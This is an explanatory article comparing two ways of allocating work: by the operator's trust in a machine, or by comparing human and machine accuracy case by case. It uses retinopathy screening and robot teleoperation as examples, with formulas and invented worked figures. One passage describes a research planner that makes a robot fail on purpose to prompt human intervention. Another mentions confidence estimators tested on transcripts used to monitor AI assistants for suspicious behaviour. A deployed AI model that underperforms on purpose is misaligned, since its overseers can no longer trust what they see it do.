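# Routing Each Case to Human or Machine by Estimated Competence, Compared with Control Based on Operator Trust

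## Human, machine and the question of who handles a case

Function allocation is the division of work between people and machines that share a job. For much of the subject's history, engineers assigned each task when they designed a system. For example, the autopilot would hold the altitude and the pilot would talk to the tower. With machine learning, a model and a person can now often do the same task, so something has to choose between them for each scan, disputed claim or stretch of driving. Some systems choose by estimating how much the operator trusts the machine, while others estimate which of the two is more likely to be right on that case.

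One example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which high blood sugar damages the vessels of the retina. It is treatable if caught early, but it remains a leading cause of blindness. Doctors screen for it by grading photographs of the back of the eye on a five-point scale, where a grade of three or more means that the patient needs a specialist at once. A neural network can grade the photographs too. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) analysed data in which doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the network about 4%.

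Going by those averages alone, the clinic should have the network grade every photograph. It could instead let the ophthalmologist take over whenever she feels uneasy about the software, or look for signs that a photograph is of a kind that the network gets wrong and she gets right. These two policies will sometimes send the same photograph to different graders.

### Dividing the work by task

The best-known attempt to settle such questions in advance is the list in Fitts (1951), *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University and nine other psychologists wrote the report for the US board then planning new air-traffic-control equipment. They judged that people were better at six things: detecting very faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning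 inductively, and exercising judgment. They judged that machines were better at five: responding to control signals quickly and with smooth force, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once. Later writers nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

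Fitts and his co-authors hedged their list heavily, writing that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build and that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion. In 1962 Fitts said that trying to make a list at all had been a trap. Machines can now do some of the things the list counted as human strengths in 1951. The network at the eye clinic, for example, works by recognising patterns.

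A fixed division of work between human and machine can still be useful when the task is uniform. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) had 26 people remove simulated surface damage with a tool on a robot arm, a stand-in for jobs such as smoothing an aircraft fan blade. In one arrangement the person steered the tool and the robot pressed down, and in the other they swapped roles. Fitts's list favours the first arrangement, which produced significantly less overblending (grinding where there is no damage) than the second, along with less frustration and a stronger sense of autonomy. But the damage spots were the same size and the same distance apart in every trial, and the experimenters only shifted, rotated or flipped the layout, so there was little reason to expect the better steerer to change from one spot to the next.

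A fixed division of tasks between human and machine depends on the same one being better every time a task recurs, and often that isn't the case. Fitts and his colleagues gave an early example from the telephone system, where the task stayed the same but the better party changed. Automatic exchanges had broken down completely under the overload that follows a disaster, when, according to informed opinion, human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through.

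Engineers responded by letting the division change while the system runs. In *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust*, Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2022) call automation fixed if its share of the work stays constant and flexible if its level or type can vary during operation. Flexible automation is adaptable when a human starts the change and adaptive when the machine does. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale of automation levels has ten steps, from no automation to full automation. The usual triggers for a change are conditions of the operator or the surroundings, such as workload, fatigue, recent performance or, in one collision-avoidance system for cars, the position of a vehicle in the next lane.

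Adaptive automation of this sort detects changes from one moment to the next, but not necessarily differences between cases. Two photographs can reach the same well-rested ophthalmologist a minute apart and differ greatly in how hard they are for a human and for a machine.

### Cases within a task

Raghu and colleagues set up some notation for those differences. A case is one item to decide, here one photograph. Each case *x* has a ground truth *a(x)*, the correct answer, which for a yes-or-no diagnosis is 1 or 0. The network's answer and the doctor's answer each incur an error when they depart from *a(x)*; write *g(x)* for the network's error and *f(x)* for the doctor's. Accuracy is the share of cases on which an answer matches the ground truth. The usual debate about automation compares two totals over all cases,

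Σ *g(x)* against Σ *f(x)*,

and awards the whole task to whoever has the smaller one.

The network averaged a 4% error rate, but it made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs and erred far more often than average on a small set. When the researchers gave the network only some of the photographs and concentrated the doctors on the rest, the combined error rate fell to about 3.5%. Some of that gain came from extra opinions rather than from choosing the right party for each photograph, because the calculation used the doctors' freed time to get more of their opinions on the remaining photographs.

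The same analysis covers a planner who considers a machine's mistake worse than a doctor's. Suppose she counts a machine error as 1.4 times as bad. The network's 4% error rate then counts as 5.6%, more than the doctors' 5.5%, so if she had to choose one or the other to grade every photograph, she would choose the doctors. But she would still want the network to grade the photographs on which it makes no errors, since zero errors remain zero under any multiplier, provided she can tell in advance which photographs those are. In this data, the algorithm could identify a large set of them.

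A system can send each case to either a person or a machine, or it can have a person check the machine's decisions. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) surveys both designs, using the example of an online forum that wants to catch hate speech and signs that a user may be at risk of self-harm. Under human oversight, a moderator sees each message with the machine's label and accepts or overrides the label, so the moderator's trust in the machine affects the outcome. In the design called learning to abstain, a router, which many papers call a rejector, assigns each message to the moderator or the machine, and only that party judges it.

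### Trust, reliance and competence

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people, within organisations and towards machines, provides the standard definition of trust. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by depending on the agent. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot engaged or accepting the machine's label and moving on.

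Lee and See link trust to reliance through a chain taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect behaviour.

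Competence is how often the machine, or the person, gets cases of a given kind right. One ophthalmologist at the clinic might think highly of the network but grade the photographs herself because the software takes too long to load. Her colleague next door might doubt the network but accept every grade it gives because his waiting room is full. Trust and reliance can therefore differ, and the network is equally accurate for both doctors.

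Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what a machine can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted an automated navigation system and failed to step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills showed distrust when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

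The mismatch between trust and competence matters more when trust determines who does the work. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) simulated a team of four agents exploring a maze. They point out that the agent best suited to a function may have a low trust rating from its teammates, and suggest that it may then be preferable to choose the next most suitable agent. Their trust score combines capability with predictability and integrity (whether an agent keeps to the team's goals and to moral and legal limits), so a skilled agent can lose a job for reasons that have little to do with skill.

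Other researchers use "trust" to mean something much closer to competence. Ali and colleagues represent a robot's "artificial trust" in a teammate as the probability that the teammate will complete a given task. They calculate it by comparing the task's requirements with a running estimate of the teammate's capabilities, based on the teammate's past successes and failures. The result is an estimate of competence that doesn't depend on any operator's attitude.

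### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Nobody can observe competence on a case until someone has answered it and someone else has checked the answer. Routers therefore usually rely on confidence, the estimated chance that an answer is right. There are several ways to measure it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, drew 20 answers to each question from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model. For multiple-choice questions, they tried both the average confidence the model reported with its most frequent answer and the share of the 20 answers that matched that answer. Human participants reported their confidence on a slider from 0 to 100.

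Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines a perfectly calibrated model as one for which

P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *C* = *c*) = *c* for every *c* from 0 to 1,

where *Ŷ* is the model's answer, *Y* the correct one and *C* the confidence. To check a model at 0.8, gather every test case on which its confidence was 0.8 and see whether 80% of those answers are right.

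Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means separation no better than chance.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. Suppose a model assigns 65% confidence to each of 1,000 cases and gets 650 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. The clinic wants to hand over the 200 cases that most need a human. Because every case has the same confidence, the clinic can only pick 200 at random, and about 70 of them will be cases the model got wrong. A second model also gets 650 right, but it assigns 90% confidence to half the cases and gets 450 of those right, and assigns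 40% to the other half and gets 200 right. If the clinic picks its 200 cases from the 40% group, it catches about 120 errors. The AUROC is 0.5 for the first model and about 0.77 for the second, although both are equally accurate and perfectly calibrated.

A score can also rank cases perfectly and be very badly calibrated. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a risk score that sits just below 0.5 for every negative case and just above 0.5 for every positive one. The equivalent for a router would be a confidence of 51% on every right answer and 49% on every wrong one. This is easier to repair than a poor ranking, because an adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order can raise the 51% to 100% and lower the 49% to 0% without changing the AUROC. Since such adjustments preserve the order, they can't produce a useful ranking from a score that ranks cases poorly.

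Xu and colleagues found this problem in a current model, GPT-5-mini. They recalibrated its confidence on 40% of their cases, and on the rest its confidence was distributed much the same way for right answers as for wrong ones. On three sets of transcripts used to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, every confidence method they tried had an AUROC of about 0.50. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared such methods and likewise found that the best-calibrated ones were not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers.

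Researchers on trust also use the word calibration, but for the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. Lee and See pair it with resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator whose trust stays at one middling level whatever the machine can do is in much the same position as the model with 65% on every case. Her level of trust may be right on average, but it doesn't help her decide when to step in.

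### Control by trust and control by comparative accuracy

Trust-gated control estimates how much the ophthalmologist trusts the network and sets the network's share of control accordingly. Competence routing instead estimates how likely she and the network each are to be right about a given photograph, and sends it to whichever has the better chance. When the network hands the photograph to her, researchers call this deferral. Both schemes rely on estimates, since nobody can observe trust directly or score an answer before the ground truth is known. They will assign photographs in the same way as long as her trust rises and falls with the network's advantage over her, and differently when it doesn't.

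## Giving control according to the operator's trust

Trust-gated control grew out of research on how people choose between running a machine by hand and leaving it on automatic, much of which began with a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments in which people operated the plant, chose how far to use its three automatic controllers, and rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A fault in a controller affected trust over several trials. A statistical model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use of the three controllers. The model also fit the results of a further experiment with different faults, in which the operators' biases matched their general attitudes to automation.

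Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, turned this into an equation in 1994. As Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, give it, the equation is

%Automatic(*t*) = *φ* · %Automatic(*t* − 1) + *A*₁ · [*T*(*t*) − *SC*(*t*)] + *A*₂ · Bias + *a*(*t*),

where %Automatic is the share of control the operator leaves to the machine at time *t*, *T* is trust, *SC* is self-confidence, Bias is the operator's standing leaning towards manual operation, and *a* is random noise. The first term represents habit. The second is the important one for engineers, because the operator's use of automation rises with the gap between trust and self-confidence.

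With invented weights of *φ* = 0.8 and *A*₁ = 5, and no bias or noise, an operator who rates her trust at 7 and her self-confidence at 5 settles at 50% automatic control, since 0.8 × 50 + 5 × 2 = 50. If a fault cuts her trust to 4, her use drops to 35% on the next trial and 23% on the one after. If her trust then returns to 7, her use rises only to about 28% on the following trial. The controller may therefore have been working perfectly again for some time before she uses it as much as she did before the fault.

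Later studies have found exceptions. Williams and colleagues cite a signal-detection experiment in which people relied on the system although they trusted it less than themselves, and another study suggesting that operators with high trust and high self-confidence tend to prefer more automation. Their own model, fitted to data from 340 people, agreed with these findings. The gap between trust and self-confidence is still a useful predictor of what operators do, but it treats someone who rates both at 9 like someone who rates both at 2.

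### From a description to a controller

An equation that describes how operators divide control doesn't guarantee that they divide it well. According to the abstract of *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, a small body of research on automation that people can switch on and off suggests that trust and self-confidence affect their choice, while the automation's accuracy and the difficulty of the task don't. Wang (2017) writes in *Trust-Based Control and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems* that improper trust leads operators of remote robots to give the robots too much or too little autonomy, which lowers performance and increases the operators' workload. She proposes that software calculate how much a sensible operator would trust the robot and divide control accordingly.

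Saeidi and Wang (2015), in *Trust and self-confidence based autonomy allocation for robotic systems*, built such a controller for choosing between manual and autonomous modes. It replaces the operator's ratings with measured performance:

*TSC*(*k*) = *a*ₜ · *P*ᵣ(*k*) − *b*ₜ · *P*ₕ(*k*).

Here *P*ᵣ is the robot's performance at time step *k*, *P*ₕ is the human's, and *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ are constants. The first product stands in for trust and the second for self-confidence, so *TSC* is a computed version of the gap in Lee and Moray's equation. The controller changes the level of autonomy to keep *TSC* between two thresholds. This draws on the Yerkes–Dodson law, the psychological finding that people perform best under moderate pressure. The controller should raise the level of autonomy when the operator is overloaded and lower it when the robot is performing badly.

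Suppose both constants are 1 and the thresholds are −0.3 and 0.3. The robot is driving itself, and its performance has fallen to 0.4 while the operator's is 0.7. *TSC* is −0.3, so the controller hands over to her. Later she is tired and her performance has dropped to 0.4, while the robot's has recovered to 0.7. *TSC* is now 0.3, so the robot takes over again. Between the thresholds, whoever has control keeps it, even if the other would do slightly better.

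This is close to a comparison of competence, and even closer to controllers that explicitly use measured performance, but it differs in two ways. First, the constants can make the controller favour one party. With *a*ₜ at 0.8 and *b*ₜ at 1, the robot has to perform 25% better than the human before *TSC* reaches zero. This is useful for imitating an operator who is slow to trust machines, but it moves the balance point away from equal performance. Second, *P*ᵣ and *P*ₕ describe how each party is performing at the time, so they don't show whether the next stretch of ground is a kind that one of them handles badly.

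In experiments, Saeidi and Wang found that the scheme could reproduce how people divide control. They also designed an algorithm that gradually steers an operator towards a better division, but tested it only in simulation. They returned to switching between fully manual and fully autonomous modes in *Incorporating Trust and Self-Confidence Analysis in the Guidance and Control* (2019), which models the gap between trust and self-confidence directly as a function of the two performances.

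### Blending the two inputs

*A Mixed-Initiative Haptic Teleoperation Strategy for Mobile Robotic Systems* (Saeidi, Wagner and Wang, 2017) describes a scheme that combines a person's commands with the robot's autonomous ones instead of choosing between them. The person drives the distant robot with a haptic device, which pushes back against the hand. The scheme scales the manual and autonomous inputs by a function of the human's modelled trust in the robot, then adds them together. It also scales the force the person feels by a function of the robot's modelled trust in the human, which reduces the person's physical effort.

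A simple blend of this general type would be

*u* = [1 − *α*(*T*)] · *u*ₕ + *α*(*T*) · *u*ᵣ,

where *u*ₕ is the human's speed command, *u*ᵣ is the robot's, and *α* rises from 0 to 1 as modelled trust *T* rises. If she asks for 0.2 metres per second and the robot's own controller asks for 0.8, then *α* = 0.25 gives 0.35 and *α* = 0.75 gives 0.65.

Changing the weights while the robot is moving can make the loop between hand and robot unstable, because variable scaling and communication delays can add energy to it. The designers used passivity theory, which guarantees that a system is stable if it never gives out more energy than it takes in, and added components that enforce this condition on each part of the loop.

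The same group used trust to choose between machines. *Trust-Based Control, Decision-Making, and Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration Systems* (Wang, 2018) outlines a version for several robots, in which the human steers one leader robot and the others follow. The system keeps reassigning the leader role to the robot with the highest computed trust.

In tests with human operators, these trust-based aids generally improved the robots' performance and reduced operators' workload compared with having them divide control by hand. Participants also generally preferred and trusted the aids. These results support computing the division from objective measures, but they can't separate the benefit of modelling trust from that of measuring performance, because the model calculates trust from performance.

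*Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024) estimated trust in both directions with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. A controller used the estimates to adjust the degree of automation continuously, repeatedly planning a short way ahead and re-weighting its goals. Twenty people used it to navigate a semi-autonomous robot. Compared with a system that switched between human and machine, it cut workload by 14.3% and raised usability by 9.9%. Smooth blending may account for much of that improvement, since the comparison system had no intermediate settings.

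### Planning around trust

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), the robot uses the person's trust to predict whether she will let it carry on, and plans accordingly. It doesn't allocate control according to trust.

The task was to clear a table holding three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object herself. Stepping in always scores zero. The other scores depend on the object:

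| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 |

If the person thinks that the robot has a probability *p* of moving the glass safely, the expected value of letting it try is 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. For the can the threshold is two thirds, and for a bottle the value is positive at any *p* above zero. So someone who thinks the robot has a 70% chance of success with every object should let it move the bottles and the can but move the glass themselves. In an early study, inexperienced participants did stop the robot from moving the glass, although it could handle everything on the table.

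The planner treats the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The visible part is which objects remain. The hidden part is the person's trust, *θ*, a number from 1 to 7. Two further components, which the researchers learned from 222 people's usable responses in an online version of the task, connect trust to events:

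- *p*(*θ*ₜ₊₁ | *θ*ₜ, *e*ₜ₊₁) is how trust changes after the robot's latest performance *e*, such as a success or a failure.
- *π*ᴴ(*a*ᴴ | *x*, *a*ᴿ, *θ*) is how likely the person is to take action *a*ᴴ, given the objects left (*x*), the robot's move (*a*ᴿ) and her trust.

The planner keeps a probability for each level of trust and updates it from what the person does. Suppose high and low trust start out equally likely, and a person with low trust takes the can away from the robot 60% of the time, compared with 10% for a person with high trust. The probability of high trust falls from 50% to about 14% if she takes the can and rises to about 69% if she leaves it. The planner then chooses the move with the highest expected total score over the rest of the task, including how each move would affect her trust and therefore her later decisions.

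The robot moved the bottles first and reached for the glass only once its estimate of the person's trust was high enough. A comparison version that ignored trust reached first for the glass, the most valuable object, and people with low initial trust stopped it. In experiments with 201 people online and 20 working beside a real robot, people intervened significantly less often with the trust-aware version.

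The robot always succeeded in those experiments, so every intervention was unnecessary. The researchers also considered a robot that was likely to drop the glass. The planner sometimes had this robot fail with the bottles on purpose, so that an overly trusting person would step in before it reached the glass. Chen and colleagues concluded that maximising trust doesn't always give the best performance. In their planner, the score and the robot's chance of success determine who ought to move the glass, and trust determines whether the person will act accordingly.

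### How designers estimate trust

All of these schemes need a number for trust, and one way to get it is to ask the operator. Lee and Moray's participants used a ten-point scale, and Chen and colleagues used a seven-point questionnaire by Bonnie Muir, one of the first researchers to study trust in automation. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) points out that Lee and Moray told people they would be assessing the plant's performance through its predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. This wording may have led people to rate trust according to performance and neglect other influences.

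Asking also interrupts the work, so designers try to infer trust from behaviour, as Chen and colleagues' planner does from interventions. Williams and colleagues' model treats trust and self-confidence as hidden states, each either high or low, and estimates them from both reliance and self-reports. But behaviour is an ambiguous signal. The eye doctor who accepts every grade because his waiting room is full would appear to trust the network completely if the system recorded only acceptances.

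Another option is to predict trust from the machine's performance. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, asked 51 people to supervise a simulated team of robots searching for survivors, and had them fill in a standard 14-question trust scale before each session. In its simplest form, their model updates trust by

*T*[*k* + 1] = *A* · *T*[*k*] + *B* · *P*[*k*] + *G* · *w*,

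where *P* is the system's performance and *w* represents the environment. The coefficients change depending on whether performance is above or below a set level, so that trust can fall faster than it rises. The researchers also grouped people with similar responses, and suggest that a group's coefficients could be used to track a new person's trust with very few questions.

Trust is a poor measure of competence because it falls more after a failure than it rises after a success. If each success adds 2 points of trust and each failure takes away 12, a machine that is right 80% of the time gains 8 points and loses 12 over five typical cases. Trust in it keeps falling, although the machine hasn't got any worse. A system that gave the machine control in proportion to estimated trust would move work to the wrong party even if the estimate were accurate.

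### When "trust" means an estimate of success

Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trust in their review of 101 papers, *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (2026). Natural trust is a robot's estimate of how much someone trusts it, and artificial trust is the robot's assessment of how far it can depend on another agent. Trust-gated control uses natural trust. Ali and colleagues use artificial trust, which they represent as the probability that an agent will complete a task.

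In their model, each task has a required level between 0 and 1 for each relevant capability, such as sensing or navigation. For each agent, the robot keeps a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound *u* on its capability. If the requirement is *λ*, the chance that the agent is good enough in that respect is

*ψ*(*λ*) = 1 if *λ* ≤ ℓ; (*u* − *λ*)/(*u* − ℓ) if ℓ < *λ* < *u*; 0 if *λ* ≥ *u*.

Artificial trust, *τ*, is the product of these values across all the capabilities the task needs, which assumes that the capabilities are independent.

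For example, a task requires 0.5 in sensing and 0.6 in navigation, and the robot estimates that a human's sensing is between 0.4 and 0.8 and their navigation between 0.5 and 0.7. The shares of these ranges above the task's requirements are (0.8 − 0.5)/0.4 = 0.75 and (0.7 − 0.6)/0.2 = 0.5, so *τ* = 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. For a new teammate, the bounds start at 0 and 1, so *τ* = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for the same task. After each attempt, the robot adjusts the bounds to bring *τ* closer to the share of attempts that have succeeded.

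The system then gives the task to the agent with the highest expected reward after subtracting the cost of using it. If success is worth 10 and the human costs 1, choosing the human is worth 3.75 − 1 = 2.75. A robot with a *τ* of only 0.3 that costs nothing is worth 3, so it gets the task. In simulations of one human working with one robot, this method earned more reward than both random allocation and an earlier method that picks the fastest capable agent.

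Ali and colleagues' measure of artificial trust compares a belief about an agent's capabilities with the demands of a task. They rightly distinguish this from capability itself, but a belief about whether someone will succeed at a particular task is what a competence router needs. They mention honesty, benevolence and integrity as other dimensions of trust but include only capability in their measure. Evidence that artificial trust works is therefore evidence for routing by competence.

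### What trust reveals about a single case

A person's trust in a machine contains some information about the machine's competence, because it reflects what she has seen the machine do. In two experiments with a simulated process plant, *Trust in automation. Part II* found that operators based their trust ratings mainly on how competent the automation seemed to them. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even when it did not affect the system's overall performance.

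A single measure of overall trust is too coarse for deciding individual cases. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), Xie, Bodala and colleagues had 400 people online decide whether to let a simulated drone act on its own or give up some points to take control themselves. After using it to search for targets, participants decided again for mapping, which needed similar abilities but could involve different goals, and for firefighting, which needed different abilities but a similar attitude to risk. Overall trust correlated strongly with people's judgments of the drone's capability and intentions. But it wasn't enough to predict whether someone would delegate a given task, because people also drew on those two judgments separately. Participants who believed that another person was flying the drone reported significantly more trust than those who thought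 it was a robot, but they didn't always delegate more.

A single trust rating can also hide how a machine's competence varies with conditions. In the search task, the more capable type of drone succeeded in 100% of missions in clear weather, 83% in rain and 66% in thunderstorms. Suppose an operator would succeed 75% of the time in any weather, her trust in the drone stays at 80 out of 100, and the system gives the drone control whenever trust is above 75. The drone then flies every mission and, if the three kinds of weather are equally common, succeeds in 83% of them. Giving her the thunderstorm missions would raise that to 86%, but the system can't identify those missions from a constant rating of 80.

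Her rating would be more useful if she changed it when she saw the forecast. A system could ask how much she trusts the drone on this mission, and her answer might reflect something the drone's sensors had missed. But the rating would still cover only the drone, and choosing between them also requires an estimate of her own chance of success. The only such estimate in Lee and Moray's equation is her self-confidence. An operator who is overconfident about flying in storms will take missions that she should leave to the drone.

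### Why designers use trust anyway

Designers have good reasons for modelling trust. *Computational Human-Robot Trust Models*, a page from Clemson University, where Saeidi and Wang did their work, calls trust the "central enabler" of people's acceptance of robots and therefore of their use. An operator who can override the machine has the final say in practice, whatever the allocation system decides. Chen and colleagues' robot could have moved the wine glass safely, but the person grabbed it first. If the controller had ignored her trust, the robot would have kept reaching for the glass and she would have kept taking it.

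A designer can also measure trust from the first minute of a new job, by asking operators about it or watching whether they intervene, before anyone has checked enough answers to estimate how often the human or the machine is right. And a loss of trust sometimes has a cause that a success rate doesn't reflect. Xie and colleagues used both cautious and risk-seeking drones, and someone might reasonably refuse to delegate to a highly capable drone because it takes risks that she wouldn't.

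## Choosing by comparative accuracy, and learning the rule from data

Competence routing compares the estimated accuracy of the human and the machine on every case, as in the comparison that would give the drone operator the thunderstorm missions. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) expressed this comparison mathematically in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, and later work builds on their formulation.

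### The team's loss and the best possible rule

Each case has features *x*, which the machine can see, and a correct answer *y*. A classifier *h* gives the machine's answer, *h*(*x*). The human gives an answer *m* and may use information that the machine lacks. The router *r* outputs 0 to let the machine answer and 1 to hand the case over. The team's loss, which here is its error rate, is

*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + 1{*m* ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ],

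where 1{ } equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over all cases. The first product counts the machine's mistakes on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the human's mistakes on the cases she receives. A mistake that the machine would have made on one of her cases costs nothing.

The best router follows from looking at one *x* at a time. Let *η*ᵧ(*x*) be the probability that answer *y* is correct for a case with features *x*. If the machine answers, it does best by giving the likeliest answer, which is right with probability maxᵧ *η*ᵧ(*x*), the highest class probability. If the human answers, she is right with probability *q*(*x*) = P(*M* = *Y* | *X* = *x*), where *M* is her answer and *Y* the correct one. The team's error rate is therefore lowest if the router hands over a case when

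maxᵧ *η*ᵧ(*x*) ≤ *q*(*x*).

The human's chance of being right, *q*(*x*), is an average over whatever she knows and the router doesn't. Suppose the ophthalmologist has each patient's notes and the router has only the photograph. Two patients with indistinguishable photographs then have the same *q*(*x*), even if the notes settle the diagnosis for one and are useless for the other.

A real router has to estimate *η* and *q*, but an estimation error does harm only if it reverses the comparison. If the human is right 60% of the time on some kind of case, the router will choose the machine whether it estimates the machine's accuracy at 90% or 97%.

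### Chow's rule

An older rule compares the machine's confidence with a fixed number. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. In the version given by Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs a fixed amount *c*, between 0 and 0.5. The system should decline when

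maxᵧ *η*ᵧ(*x*) ≤ 1 − *c*.

With *c* = 0.2, it declines whenever its highest class probability is 0.8 or less.

Chow's rule does not account for how well the next decision-maker will do on the case. It agrees with the comparative rule if the human is right with the same probability, 1 − *c*, on every case. It also agrees if the human is always right and *c* is the penalty for asking. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives Chow's rule this second way. Assuming the human is always right is reasonable for a clinic that sends declined photographs to a panel of specialists who almost never make mistakes, but less so for one that sends them to a single busy doctor.

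### An example with four kinds of case

Suppose the clinic has to decide whether each patient needs a specialist, and its photographs fall into four kinds. The numbers are invented.

| Kind | Share of cases | Machine accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| B | 20% | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| C | 20% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| D | 10% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Suppose also that the network is perfectly calibrated, meaning its confidence on each kind of case equals its accuracy on that kind. Each policy's accuracy is then the average accuracy of whoever handles each of the four kinds, weighted by that kind's share of the cases.

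| Policy | Handed to the human | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Better party on average | None | 85.0% |
| Human alone | A, B, C, D | 78.6% |
| Confidence threshold of 0.6 | C | 84.0% |
| Confidence threshold of 0.8 | B, C | 85.6% |
| Confidence threshold of 0.9 | B, C, D | 82.6% |
| Comparative rule | B | 86.6% |

The comparative rule hands over only B, the one kind on which the doctor is more accurate than the network. This results in 16 fewer errors per 1,000 photographs than using the network alone. No confidence threshold can match it, because the network is less sure about C than about B, so any threshold high enough to hand over B also hands over C, on which the doctor is no more accurate than chance and the network is slightly better.

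If the clinic set its threshold at the doctor's average accuracy of 78.6%, it would hand over only C and score 84.0%, which is worse than using no router. That threshold would be right if she were equally accurate on everything. The network's uncertainty correctly identifies the hard photographs, but they are hard for her too.

Trust-gated control with a single trust level for all photographs can't do better than 85.0%. Depending on that level, it sends every photograph to the network, sends every photograph to the doctor, or uses the same mixture of the two for every photograph, which scores between 78.6% and 85.0%.

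### Adding a cost for the human's time

The comparison so far treats the doctor's time as free. Mozannar and Sontag allow for an extra cost each time the human handles a case. If each look costs *c*, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error, the router should hand over a case only when

maxᵧ *η*ᵧ(*x*) ≤ *q*(*x*) − *c*.

For kind B this means 0.80 ≤ 0.88 − *c*, so handing over reduces the total loss as long as *c* is below 0.08. If an error costs the clinic $500, the clinic should pay up to $40 for the doctor to look at a photograph of kind B. At $25 a look, *c* is 0.05. The team then loses 13.4% in errors plus 1% for the doctor's time (0.05 on a fifth of the cases), or 14.4% in total, against 15% for the network alone. At $40 the two totals are equal, and above that the network should handle everything.

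The cost of deferral can vary. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that can pass questions to human experts with limited capacity, so the cost depends on the state of the system. In the clinic, a photograph of kind B might be worth handing to the doctor on a quiet morning, but not when 30 patients are waiting.

### Learning when to hand over

A router has to learn the comparison from past cases. Each training example consists of the features, the human's answer and the ground truth, which is often the hardest of the three to obtain.

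Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer as an extension of rejection learning, which trains a classifier that can pass on a case at a constant penalty *γ*. The quantity to minimise in rejection learning is

Σᵢ [ (1 − *r*ᵢ) · loss(*y*ᵢ, machine's answer) + *r*ᵢ · *γ* ],

where *r*ᵢ is 1 if the system passes on case *i*. Madras and colleagues replaced the constant with the loss on the human's own answer:

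Σᵢ [ (1 − *r*ᵢ) · loss(*y*ᵢ, machine's answer) + *r*ᵢ · loss(*y*ᵢ, human's answer) ].

They proved that the two objectives are equivalent, given suitable penalties, if the human's loss is the same on every case. Their example of a human whose loss varies is a doctor who backs up a melanoma detector. The detector is bad at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, so rejection learning would pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the detector should keep those cases.

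Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, can't adjust a router that outputs only 0 or 1, because small changes to the network mostly leave the output the same. Madras and colleagues had the network output a probability of deferring, and during training they used a smooth approximation to randomly sampling the decision from that probability.

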